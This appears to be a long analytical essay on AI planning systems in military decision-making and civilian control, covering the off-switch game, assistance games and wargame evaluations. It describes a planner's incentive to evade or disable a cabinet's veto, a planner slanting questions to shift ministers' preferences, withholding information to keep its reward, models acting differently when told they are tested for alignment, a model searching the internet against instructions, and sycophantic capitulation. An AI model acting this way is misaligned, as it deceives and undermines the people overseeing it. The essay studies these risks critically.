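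*Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)*

For a human who always decides correctly, this becomes

*Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))*

which is never negative. In Velden the fallback is the limited offensive, so U is what the cabinet gains or loses by choosing the full one instead, either 40 or −160. Δ is then the smaller of 0.5 × 40 and 0.5 × 160, which is 20. That is exactly the difference between the cautious planner's 60 and the 80 that asking yields before its cost.

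The result depends on the planner's uncertainty about the aim. If the planner assigns probability 1 to a single aim, Δ is at best zero. If it also expects the human to make mistakes, Δ is negative. A fixed-objective planner that can avoid her veto therefore has an incentive to do so, meaning only that avoiding it gets a higher score.

Uncertainty does not guarantee deference either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a human who sometimes errs. If the planner's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

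*Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)*

where π′(U) is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrides the planner's best guess. Waiting pays when the planner is very unsure and her decisions track what is good for her. It doesn't pay for a self-driving car with a toddler on board to offer her the off switch.

Suppose Velden's ministers misreport their concern about escalation with probability e. Asking is then worth 75 − 100e, so it beats the limited offensive only if e is below 15 percent. This is sensible decision theory but a poor basis for civilian control. Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong still applies when their error rate reaches 15 percent. A cabinet doesn't really have a veto if that veto depends on the planner's estimate of the cabinet's competence. Builders who accept Feaver's principle would have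 to keep the veto out of the planner's calculation and use the formula only to decide which questions are worth asking.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges another limit of its model, in which the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. A planner that could also learn the ministers' views from their emails might score higher by disabling the veto, reading the emails and deciding for itself. Builders can't fix this by making the planner as uncertain as possible, because a planner with no information about what ministers want can't choose sensible plans to show them.

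### From lemons to houses to household chores

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny settings, such as a grid where a person wants to collect lemons or gemstones. The machine has to plan several steps ahead while the goal is uncertain, which takes a lot of computation. It also needs a good model of how people behave.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built the first assistant that handled a game with a very large number of possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning barely helped, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it learned to do almost nothing. In their system, a neural network predicts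 the finished house and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert did about 3 percent of the work. Real players rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and a human expert's at 4.0. The first assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

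The best model of the builder came partly from recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. Comparable recordings of cabinets choosing wars would be much harder to collect. A cabinet also can't correct an offensive with an action as small as a builder breaking one block to show that a wall is too high.

Later work moves from blocks to language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has the assistant keep a list of possible goals in ordinary words, with a probability for each, and lets the goals change during a conversation. This would be an improvement for a cabinet, because ministers could read the planner's guesses about what they want and object. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game that the two players repeat many times, with a preference that may differ in each round. It offers learning methods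 with mathematical guarantees, but also proves fundamental limits on how much an assistant can learn in the setting it calls adaptive.

The work closest to the escalation example is by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant imagines several things the user might mean, simulates the answer to a question under each, and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if

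*V(ask) > V(act)*

where V(ask) is the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the cost of asking and answering. For Velden's planner these are 75 and 60. On a test of household tasks, with a language model playing the user, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A system that its developers had trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning, so builders can't count on a cleverer planner to consult people more.

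In one version of a question-answering test, users could easily correct a wrong answer, and the method often inferred that it should answer first and let them object. In war, the same reasoning favours asking first, because the correction comes after the offensive has started.

### What if the leader has no settled aim?

In the original definition, θ is "static" and the person knows it from the start. The Minecraft players could see a transparent blueprint of the house they were to build. But none of Velden's ministers had decided what twenty villages were worth before the general brought them three courses of action, and there may have been no fact about it for a planner to discover.

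*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not uncertainty about whether she has one at all. If some values can't be weighed on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the "true" function that the machine tries to estimate does not exist.

A defender could answer that θ should stand for what the cabinet would conclude after a full discussion. This natural repair brings the game much nearer to Cohen, but the conclusion can depend on what the ministers see first. They may settle on the dam if the general opens with the casualty figures, or on the valley if he opens with photographs of the villages. A planner that estimates their conclusion and also chooses what to show them first is estimating something it partly controls.

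Plenty of evidence shows that questions affect answers. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use decades of research in psychology and economics to argue that people often form their preferences on the spot. In one classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want is itself an intervention. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people and rewording the question changed the preferences they expressed, which helped an algorithm learn their underlying judgements more accurately. The purpose was benign, but a planner that can reword questions could also use that ability to change people's answers rather than clarify them.

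### How shaping the aim raises the score

Suppose Velden's planner can slant its question about escalation by mentioning the ally's past bluffs and leaving out the two occasions when the ally went to war. This raises from 50 to 90 percent the chance that the cabinet ends up caring little about escalation. The planner then acts on the answer as before. Its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 − 5, or 91, compared with 75 for the honest question.

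The result is much worse when judged by the concerns the ministers started with. Out of 100 such cabinets, 50 cared little all along and score 100 each. Another 40 cared a lot until the planner changed their minds, and they score −100 each by their original concerns. The remaining 10 still care and score 60 each. The average is 16, or 11 after subtracting 5 for asking.

The incentive to slant the question therefore depends on whose judgement counts. In the standard assistance game, θ can't change, and the planner earns its reward from the true θ, whatever the ministers say. Slanting the question would only spoil the planner's own evidence, and it would score 11. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues can say that assistance games remove incentives to deceive. The score is 91 when the ministers' concerns really do change, as they do when a cabinet learns during a war, and the planner's reward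 follows the changed concerns.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model for such cases. In an ordinary decision problem, an action changes the state of the world. In theirs it can also change the person's values, beliefs and moods, written together as θ:

*T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)*

The same event may then be good according to one θ and bad according to another, so designers have to decide which θ to evaluate it by. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

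They compared eight possible objectives and found a serious fault in each. The table applies five of them to Velden.

| Whose judgement scores the plan | Effect on the planner | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinet before the discussion | Slanting scores 11, so it asks honestly | It ignores whatever ministers learn later |
| The cabinet at the end | Slanting scores 91 | It rewards any influence that ministers come to approve of |
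| The cabinet at each moment | Slanting pays if the war lasts long enough | Later approval can outweigh early objections |
| The cabinet as it would have become without the planner | It gets no credit for winning ministers over | It gets no credit for helping them to learn either |
| Every version of the cabinet | It acts only if all of them would be at least as well off as with no planner | It may do nothing |

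Fixing the cabinet's initial judgement as the objective brings back much of the normal theory, even though it looks safest. Suppose ministers learn from an honest briefing that the ally has just disbanded half its army, and they stop worrying about escalation. A planner that scores plans by their first opinion would still choose the dam. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related problem with fixed rewards. If a capable system predicts that people will rewrite its reward once they know more, it may withhold information to keep the reward it has. A planner with a fixed objective can therefore have a reason to manage what the cabinet hears.

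Scoring plans by the final judgement has the opposite problem, and changing the numbers won't fix it. If the honest briefing about the ally's army also moves the odds from 50 to 90 percent, the planner gets the same score of 91. The unequal dialogue is supposed to change leaders' minds, so a rule against all influence would forbid the honest briefing along with the slanted one. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical structure can fit both a story where the influence seems sinister and one where it seems welcome. The difference is whether the planner told the truth and left out nothing important, which the payoffs don't reflect.

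### Limits on a planner's influence

The last row of the table is the remedy that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

*EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could come to have*

where EU_θ is the expected value as judged by θ. This would block the slanted question, but it is very strict. Suppose that without the planner the cabinet would take the dam, worth 60. A cabinet that cares a lot about escalation would answer the honest question, take the dam anyway and end up with 55. By that cabinet's judgement, even asking was a mistake. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule may permit only inaction, and suggest that this may be a reason to reconsider building the system.

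Kanwal and Tran would instead have designers measure how a system affects what people come to want, and keep that influence within bounds. Velden, for example, could compare how ministers' views move after a planner's briefing with how they move after a plain statement of the same facts, and limit the difference for each briefing and for the whole war. The slanted question moved the odds by 40 percentage points, which would exceed any reasonable limit. The comparison would be hard to make because a government fights a particular war once, with one cabinet. Somebody would have to use exercises or other groups of officials to estimate how the ministers would have responded to the plain statement.

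Another approach is to keep people's options open instead of inferring their aim. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that tries to bring people quickly to points where they have many choices. It fills in the predictable text and leaves the important design decisions to them. A planner built on this principle might favour taking the dam first, because the cabinet could still go on to the villages later but could not undo a war with Karst's ally. The planner would also have less to gain from changing what ministers care about. But some options are more valuable than others. If Karst uses the pause to fortify the villages, taking the dam first will have closed off an option too, and the planner would need some idea of what the villages are worth to the cabinet to judge whether that matters.

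Ministers might also judge a planner by its readiness to consult them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to seek human input could signal good alignment, because a badly aligned system loses more when humans overrule it. They warn against just counting the questions, because a system could ask often about matters where it expects agreement and not about the rest. Velden's planner, for example, could consult the cabinet forty times about roads, bridges and fuel without mentioning the ally.

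## How current AI systems perform as planners and advisers

Each design for an AI planner depends on abilities that researchers can test. A fixed-objective planner has to turn an aim into workable plans. A planner that takes part in an unequal dialogue also has to answer questions about its plans, stand by a sound estimate when a minister dislikes it, and raise considerations it wasn't given. Researchers have measured the ability to produce workable plans most directly, and AI systems have done well at it.

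### Plans from a given aim

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 to see whether software could help battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the second, they had to decide how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But developers had only two weeks to write the tools, and some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle and hard to catch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for the wrong weather. The Air Force's more favorable official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed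 and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

The third experiment took place that September at the Las Vegas site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis. Six companies and an Air Force team brought tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem, from planning an air strike to protecting a Navy vessel adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

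The gap between 48 and 97 percent probably exaggerates the software's advantage. The higher figure is for a single tool, and the Air Force published no average for the rest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the company behind the best tool had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing beforehand (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the organisers deliberately put the people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' experience. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

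The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that developers have fixed the weather errors from the second experiment.

A government that bought such a tool would also have to prepare the data itself. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that the Pentagon pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, which suggests the work is substantial. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) still think the result changes the assumptions behind how armies staff headquarters. Once someone has prepared a problem, software can weigh competing constraints far faster than a staff can.

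That seems right, but they explain that "viable" here means roughly that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available. A plan to retake the whole of Velden's valley could pass that test even if the ministers would rather give up the villages than accept another 5,200 casualties. The experiment therefore measured what a commander is expected to do under the normal theory, and only at the tactical level.

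The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, launched a larger system called Agent Network in June 2026. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Agent Network builds on the Maven software that American forces used against Iran, and commanders still make every targeting decision. The department promised rigorous testing but released no results with the announcement, so outsiders can't compare the system with the tools at Nellis.

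Agent Network can offer options before anyone asks for them. In Velden, such a system might detect a Karst supply convoy and offer three ways to destroy it while the cabinet is waiting for Karst's reply to a peace offer. Unrequested options may sound like what presidents have wanted from their generals, but the cabinet would first want to know whether to attack any convoys that week.

### An oral examination at the Army War College

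Senior officers at the US Army War College take an oral examination after their core courses. A student answers each question for about five minutes, and then examiners ask follow-up questions for another ten. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), faculty examined four commercial AI systems in spoken conversation in February and March 2026, using the same questions and grading rules. All four systems passed without receiving any course materials.

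| System | Average grade | Under questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A (3.98) | Long, structured answers, with a framework stated first |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | B+ (3.38) | Brief answers; hard to steer away from the first one |
| Grok 4.2 | B+ (3.38) | Good openings that shrank to bullet points within 20 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 | B+ (3.28) | A strong first answer, then a steep decline |

The scores are out of 4.33. At least one examiner gave ChatGPT a B-minus in one category, which would be a failing grade for a student, but its combined grades were high enough to pass.

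The follow-up questions were more informative than the grades. ChatGPT often spoke for only 30 seconds when examiners had asked for five minutes. One panel found that it kept returning to deterrence theory, and examiners could not always move it to a deeper framework. ChatGPT also searched the internet against instructions and referred to a curriculum it had never received. Gemini's answers became repetitive by the third question, and one examiner would have given it high grades on its first answer alone. The other systems also got worse as the questioning went on, but less than Gemini did. When asked to grade itself, Gemini gave itself two As and an A-minus, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B-plus.

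Cohen's statesmen sometimes questioned their generals for months, so a decline within an hour would be a serious weakness in an adviser. Some of the decline may have come from the voice software, since Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes. A cabinet that typed its questions might have had better results.

All four systems also tended to give way when an examiner challenged them. When challenged about a planning error, Claude immediately replied, "Of course. You're right." Grok agreed just as quickly that its answers had been too tactical. Boyce and colleagues treat this as a weakness, and note that human students sometimes do it too. But an adviser that has made an error should admit it. To find out whether a system recognises its mistakes or simply agrees with people, examiners would have to challenge its correct answers as well. If a Velden minister complains that 6,000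 casualties sounds too high and the planner lowers the figure without new evidence, it is as little use to her as a general who avoids giving ministers bad news.

The grades are fairly weak evidence. There were only eight examiners, and all of them knew they were talking to AI. One gave grades in the A range but, in a survey afterwards, predicted grades from below average to failing. Six of the eight rated the systems average or better compared with graduating students. Claude's lead over the others was statistically significant and appeared on all three panels, but the calculation treated dozens of category grades from the same few people as separate observations. The examination also tests knowledge of the frameworks of strategy rather than the ability to decide well when lives depend on it.

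### Considerations that nobody mentioned

A good adviser sometimes answers a question that the leader didn't think to ask. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which Donovan, an AI planning assistant from Scale AI, failed to do this. In at least one of the exercises, Donovan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

On 1 July, Army officers training as strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The first recommendation from Donovan, an AI system, was far more aggressive than the policy the students chose. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought an important omission, and Donovan did not mention it either. On 18 July, a team in a Pacific war game asked Donovan for an initial plan. The plan ignored resource limits, and the team took half an hour to notice, partly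 because people trusted the system.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by its nature, can't make the inferences that an unprecedented situation requires. They call their evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't support a claim that broad. The students overlooked Taiwan too, but that doesn't show that people can't think of it. Earlier, in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) had blamed Donovan's failures on narrower faults that developers can work on, such as weak calculation and poor reasoning about geography.

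Newer models do sometimes introduce relevant facts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models generic crisis scenarios and varied which country had to decide. In a hand-checked sample, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which the models had to supply themselves. When the researchers let models reject all the listed options, they proposed something else in 40 of 136 answers. In arms control, every such proposal was some form of conditional cooperation, which the original list had left out. This resembles the fourth course of action that Velden's minister discovered by asking about casualties. But most of the alternatives combined or qualified options already on the list, so the experiment is only modest evidence that models can find a course nobody has considered.

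### Unclear and changing aims

These tests show very little about whether a planner would ask ministers what they want. At Nellis, the briefing already contained the commander's intent. At the War College, the examiners asked all the questions. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format gave models no way to request more information. A model that would have asked how much the government feared escalation had to choose a level of force instead.

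The closest evidence is still Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test on household tasks, in which ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. That result may not carry over to decisions about war.

Even less evidence exists on how AI planners handle changing aims. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the models in their experiments had no reliable memory beyond their context windows, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Velden's cabinet might give up four villages in October, demand one of them back in November, and expect the planner to know in December which aim is current. A useful test would change the aim between sessions and check whether later plans still pursued the old one. The tests at Nellis and the War College were too short for this.

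### What makes a model favour war?

When ministers leave their aim incomplete, the planner's own tendencies may shape the rest of it. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, measured some of these tendencies with a conjoint experiment, which varies several facts in a story at once and estimates how much each one affects the answer. He told GPT-4o mini that it led a country considering an invasion and asked for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely invading. Each of five scenarios had seven facts that could take one of two values, making 128 versions per scenario. The model answered every version 100 times, giving 64,000 answers.

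The average score was about 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four, which Chupilkin finds concerning. However, the size of each effect depends on how much the experiment varied that factor. The chance of victory rose from at most 30 percent to at least 70, while civilian deaths rose only from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000. The model might have responded very differently if the higher figure had been 500,000.

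He repeated the experiment with four other models, whose averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most also gave the greatest weight to support and victory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, because a higher chance of victory made it less inclined to invade.

All of those models are now old, but Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The test used a single scenario, a war to force another government to change its policy, and varied five facts, each either "low" or "high". Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

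That sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12.

The extra sentence mainly weakened the reasons for war. Measured against the spread of each model's answers, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 standard deviations to 0.79. Military deaths and economic damage also mattered less than before. The effect of high civilian casualties moved only from 0.81 to 0.88, a change small enough to be chance, so civilian casualties became the top consideration mainly because the others lost weight.

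Chupilkin says that this does not show deception. Ministers are also unlikely to begin their questions with such an unusually blunt sentence, but an official testing a planner might well write something similar. If Velden's defence ministry told the planner that it was checking its values, the ministry could approve a planner that gave great weight to the villagers during the test, and then receive plans that gave more weight to winning. A ministry can reduce this risk by running the same cases with and without any mention of a test.

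### Different answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether models give consistent advice. The team was from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, which sells Donovan. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and some of the wording, and gave each prompt to each of eight models five times. In the scenarios about escalation, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

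Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but the models chose to threaten their use much more often. Together, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE and 23 percent from GLM, both Chinese models. The rate also varied by deciding country, averaging 31 percent across models for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of it may reflect real differences in how states plan to use nuclear weapons.

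All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model, one that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time, would give five matching answers only about 44 percent of the time. But a minister who asked that model the same question twice would still get two different recommendations about a quarter of the time. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in at least one other.

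This inconsistency is a particular problem in a dialogue. Suppose a Velden minister asks about the ally's army, and the planner then switches its recommendation from the valley to the dam. She will naturally think her question revealed something, although the planner might have switched anyway. She would need to ask the original question several times to learn how much the planner's answers vary by chance. Consistency alone would not make the planner safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

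Language can also affect a model's advice. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that asking for the reasoning in Japanese instead of English made some models much less likely to advise a nuclear strike. Velden and Karst might therefore get different advice from the same model.

### Longer crises and deadlines

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how models behave as a crisis develops, which a single question can't show. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

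Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. It lost every game without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of them. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won 75 percent of the time. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. There were also only a few games of each kind. But Velden's war has a deadline too, because snow closes the pass in November, and a planner that looked cautious in July might give very different advice in late October.

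The models made no concessions in 329 turns of play, even when they were losing. The list of actions included eight, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating action they chose was to return to the starting line.

This matters for the choice between the two designs because in an unequal dialogue a leader has to be able to settle for less. A planner that never suggested leaving the villages to Karst would be a poor fit for a cabinet that might prefer to do so. But Payne's models were playing leaders in a contest, and every game ended with a winner. A model might be more likely to recommend the smaller aim if ministers asked it to compare the dam with the valley, but Payne did not test this.

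The models' forecasts could also leave out dangers that their own analysis had raised. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It then predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. A minister who reads only the forecast will miss such a danger, so she would have to ask the planner which dangers it had considered and why it had discounted them.

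Models' behaviour also changed over time in an earlier set of simulations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked some civilian targets, from an average of 0.9 per simulation for Gemini to about 3.5 for Llama. A score for the civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

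A model's name is not enough to predict that risk. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' separate questions, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. The two figures measure different things, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a question gives it only one. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the versions they tested. They add that a model may behave differently once a ministry gives it instructions, documents and tools, so the ministry would have to test its planner in the form ministers will use.

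## Superior argument and speed: two obstacles to dialogue with an AI planner

Builders can probably correct a planner that gives way to ministers or forgets which villages the ministers want. A much better planner would bring different problems. Its record might become so good that ministers no longer dared to reject its advice. And if Karst had an equally fast machine, Velden's planner might have to fight at a pace that left no time for questions.

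### When advice becomes costly to reject

Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, described the problem of military advice that is too risky for leaders to reject. He argued that civilians could dispute military advice because it had always been a matter of opinion. Software that finds patterns in war games, simulations and past campaigns would bring that opinion closer to fact. Generals would still be wrong sometimes, but a politician who overruled one and then failed would find the decision harder to explain.

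Echevarria's main example is General Shinseki's estimate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The figure rested on Shinseki's experience, so Wolfowitz could dismiss it. Dismissing a figure backed by a trusted forecast would have been much riskier. Echevarria points out that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz eventually lost their positions, and that Americans tend to respect officers more than politicians. He expects leaders to keep the legal right to overrule the military but seldom risk using it, so fear would lead them to behave much as the normal theory recommends.

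Officers would feel the pressure too, because after a defeat the army might censure a commander who had ignored the software's recommendation. Velden's general would therefore have a reason to agree with the planner, so the general's agreement might not give the cabinet a second, independent opinion.

Ministers could buy analytics of their own. Echevarria foresaw an arms race in which the firm with the best record joined politicians and officers as a third party to the dialogue. The supplier of an AI planner could have even more influence, because its engineers also decide what the planner counts as a harm and when it asks a question. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political choices built into a system's design, where commanders can't see them. In Velden, a default weight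 for the risk of a wider war might decide which plan came first, and no minister would know that an engineer had chosen that weight.

Echevarria called his article speculative, and one of his examples suggests a limit to the argument. West Point's football team uses analytics to decide whether to try to keep the ball on its last attempt or kick it away. When it tried to keep the ball, it succeeded 85.7 percent of the time in 2018 and 66.7 percent in 2019. A team faces that choice many times a season under the same rules, whereas Velden will fight over this valley once. A planner can build up a record of predicting fuel consumption, and perhaps casualties in familiar kinds of attack, but not whether Karst's ally will enter the war. Ministers may still trust its prediction about the ally because its fuel predictions were right.

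He also expected better analytics to help the generals more than the politicians, even if the politicians bought their own. But a civilian with a good planner could use it to challenge the generals or to catch his own mistakes. Wolfowitz could have used one to see why an occupation might need more troops than the invasion. Better analytics may therefore strengthen ministers against generals while making both more dependent on the software.

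### How often people follow wrong advice

Echevarria's leaders defer because they fear the consequences of being wrong, but people also defer to AI when they have nothing to fear. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes three experiments from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). More than 1,300 people solved reasoning problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

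People working without a chatbot got about 46 percent of problems right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accuracy rose to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31 percent when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90 percent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

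People could still benefit from consulting the chatbot. Their accuracy rose 25 points when it was right and fell 15 when it was wrong, so access raised average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. A planner that is right nine times in ten would easily exceed that threshold. But a cabinet decides on a particular war only once, and a wrong answer on that occasion could bring in Karst's ally.

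Shaw and Nave found that people questioned wrong advice far more often when they were rewarded for accuracy and got immediate feedback on each answer. Money alone seems to help less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested a model that was usually wrong on the questions, so relying on it could not be sensible delegation. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent with the AI, and "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 percent. Paying people for accuracy raised those figures only to 16 and 8 percent. Ministers have strong reasons to be right about a war, but they may wait months for feedback.

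Future officers did better in a different task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Each person judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the others about 18 percent. Training may explain the difference, though the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the others in 2022.

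Both rates are far below Shaw and Nave's 80 percent, possibly because Kahn and colleagues made participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice, while Shaw and Nave let theirs ask the chatbot first. The tasks differ too much to be sure. Still, Velden's ministers would lose little by writing down which course they favour, and why, before they open the planner.

Ministers can also be too suspicious. Cadets and civilians often kept their own answer when the AI was right, although some may have been confident in their answer rather than suspicious of the AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when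 it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the same is true of AI planners, ministers will check a planner less as it improves, so they will be less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

### What conversation adds

A dialogue gives a planner more opportunity to persuade than a written plan does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation moved people's political opinions more than a static message from the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

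Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

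The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Prompting the model to supply facts was among the most effective ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, including appeals to emotion and requests for gradually larger commitments, raised them the most, by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

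Signing a petition is much easier than ordering an offensive, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. A cabinet also has rivals and generals, and usually has more than seven minutes to decide. But the result shows a weakness in Kanwal and Tran's proposal to measure how a planner changes people's views. Suppose three Velden ministers already lean towards the full offensive. The planner suggests moving fuel forward as a precaution, then calling up reserves, then setting a date. A survey might find no change in their opinions, even though they had gone from leaning towards an offensive to scheduling one.

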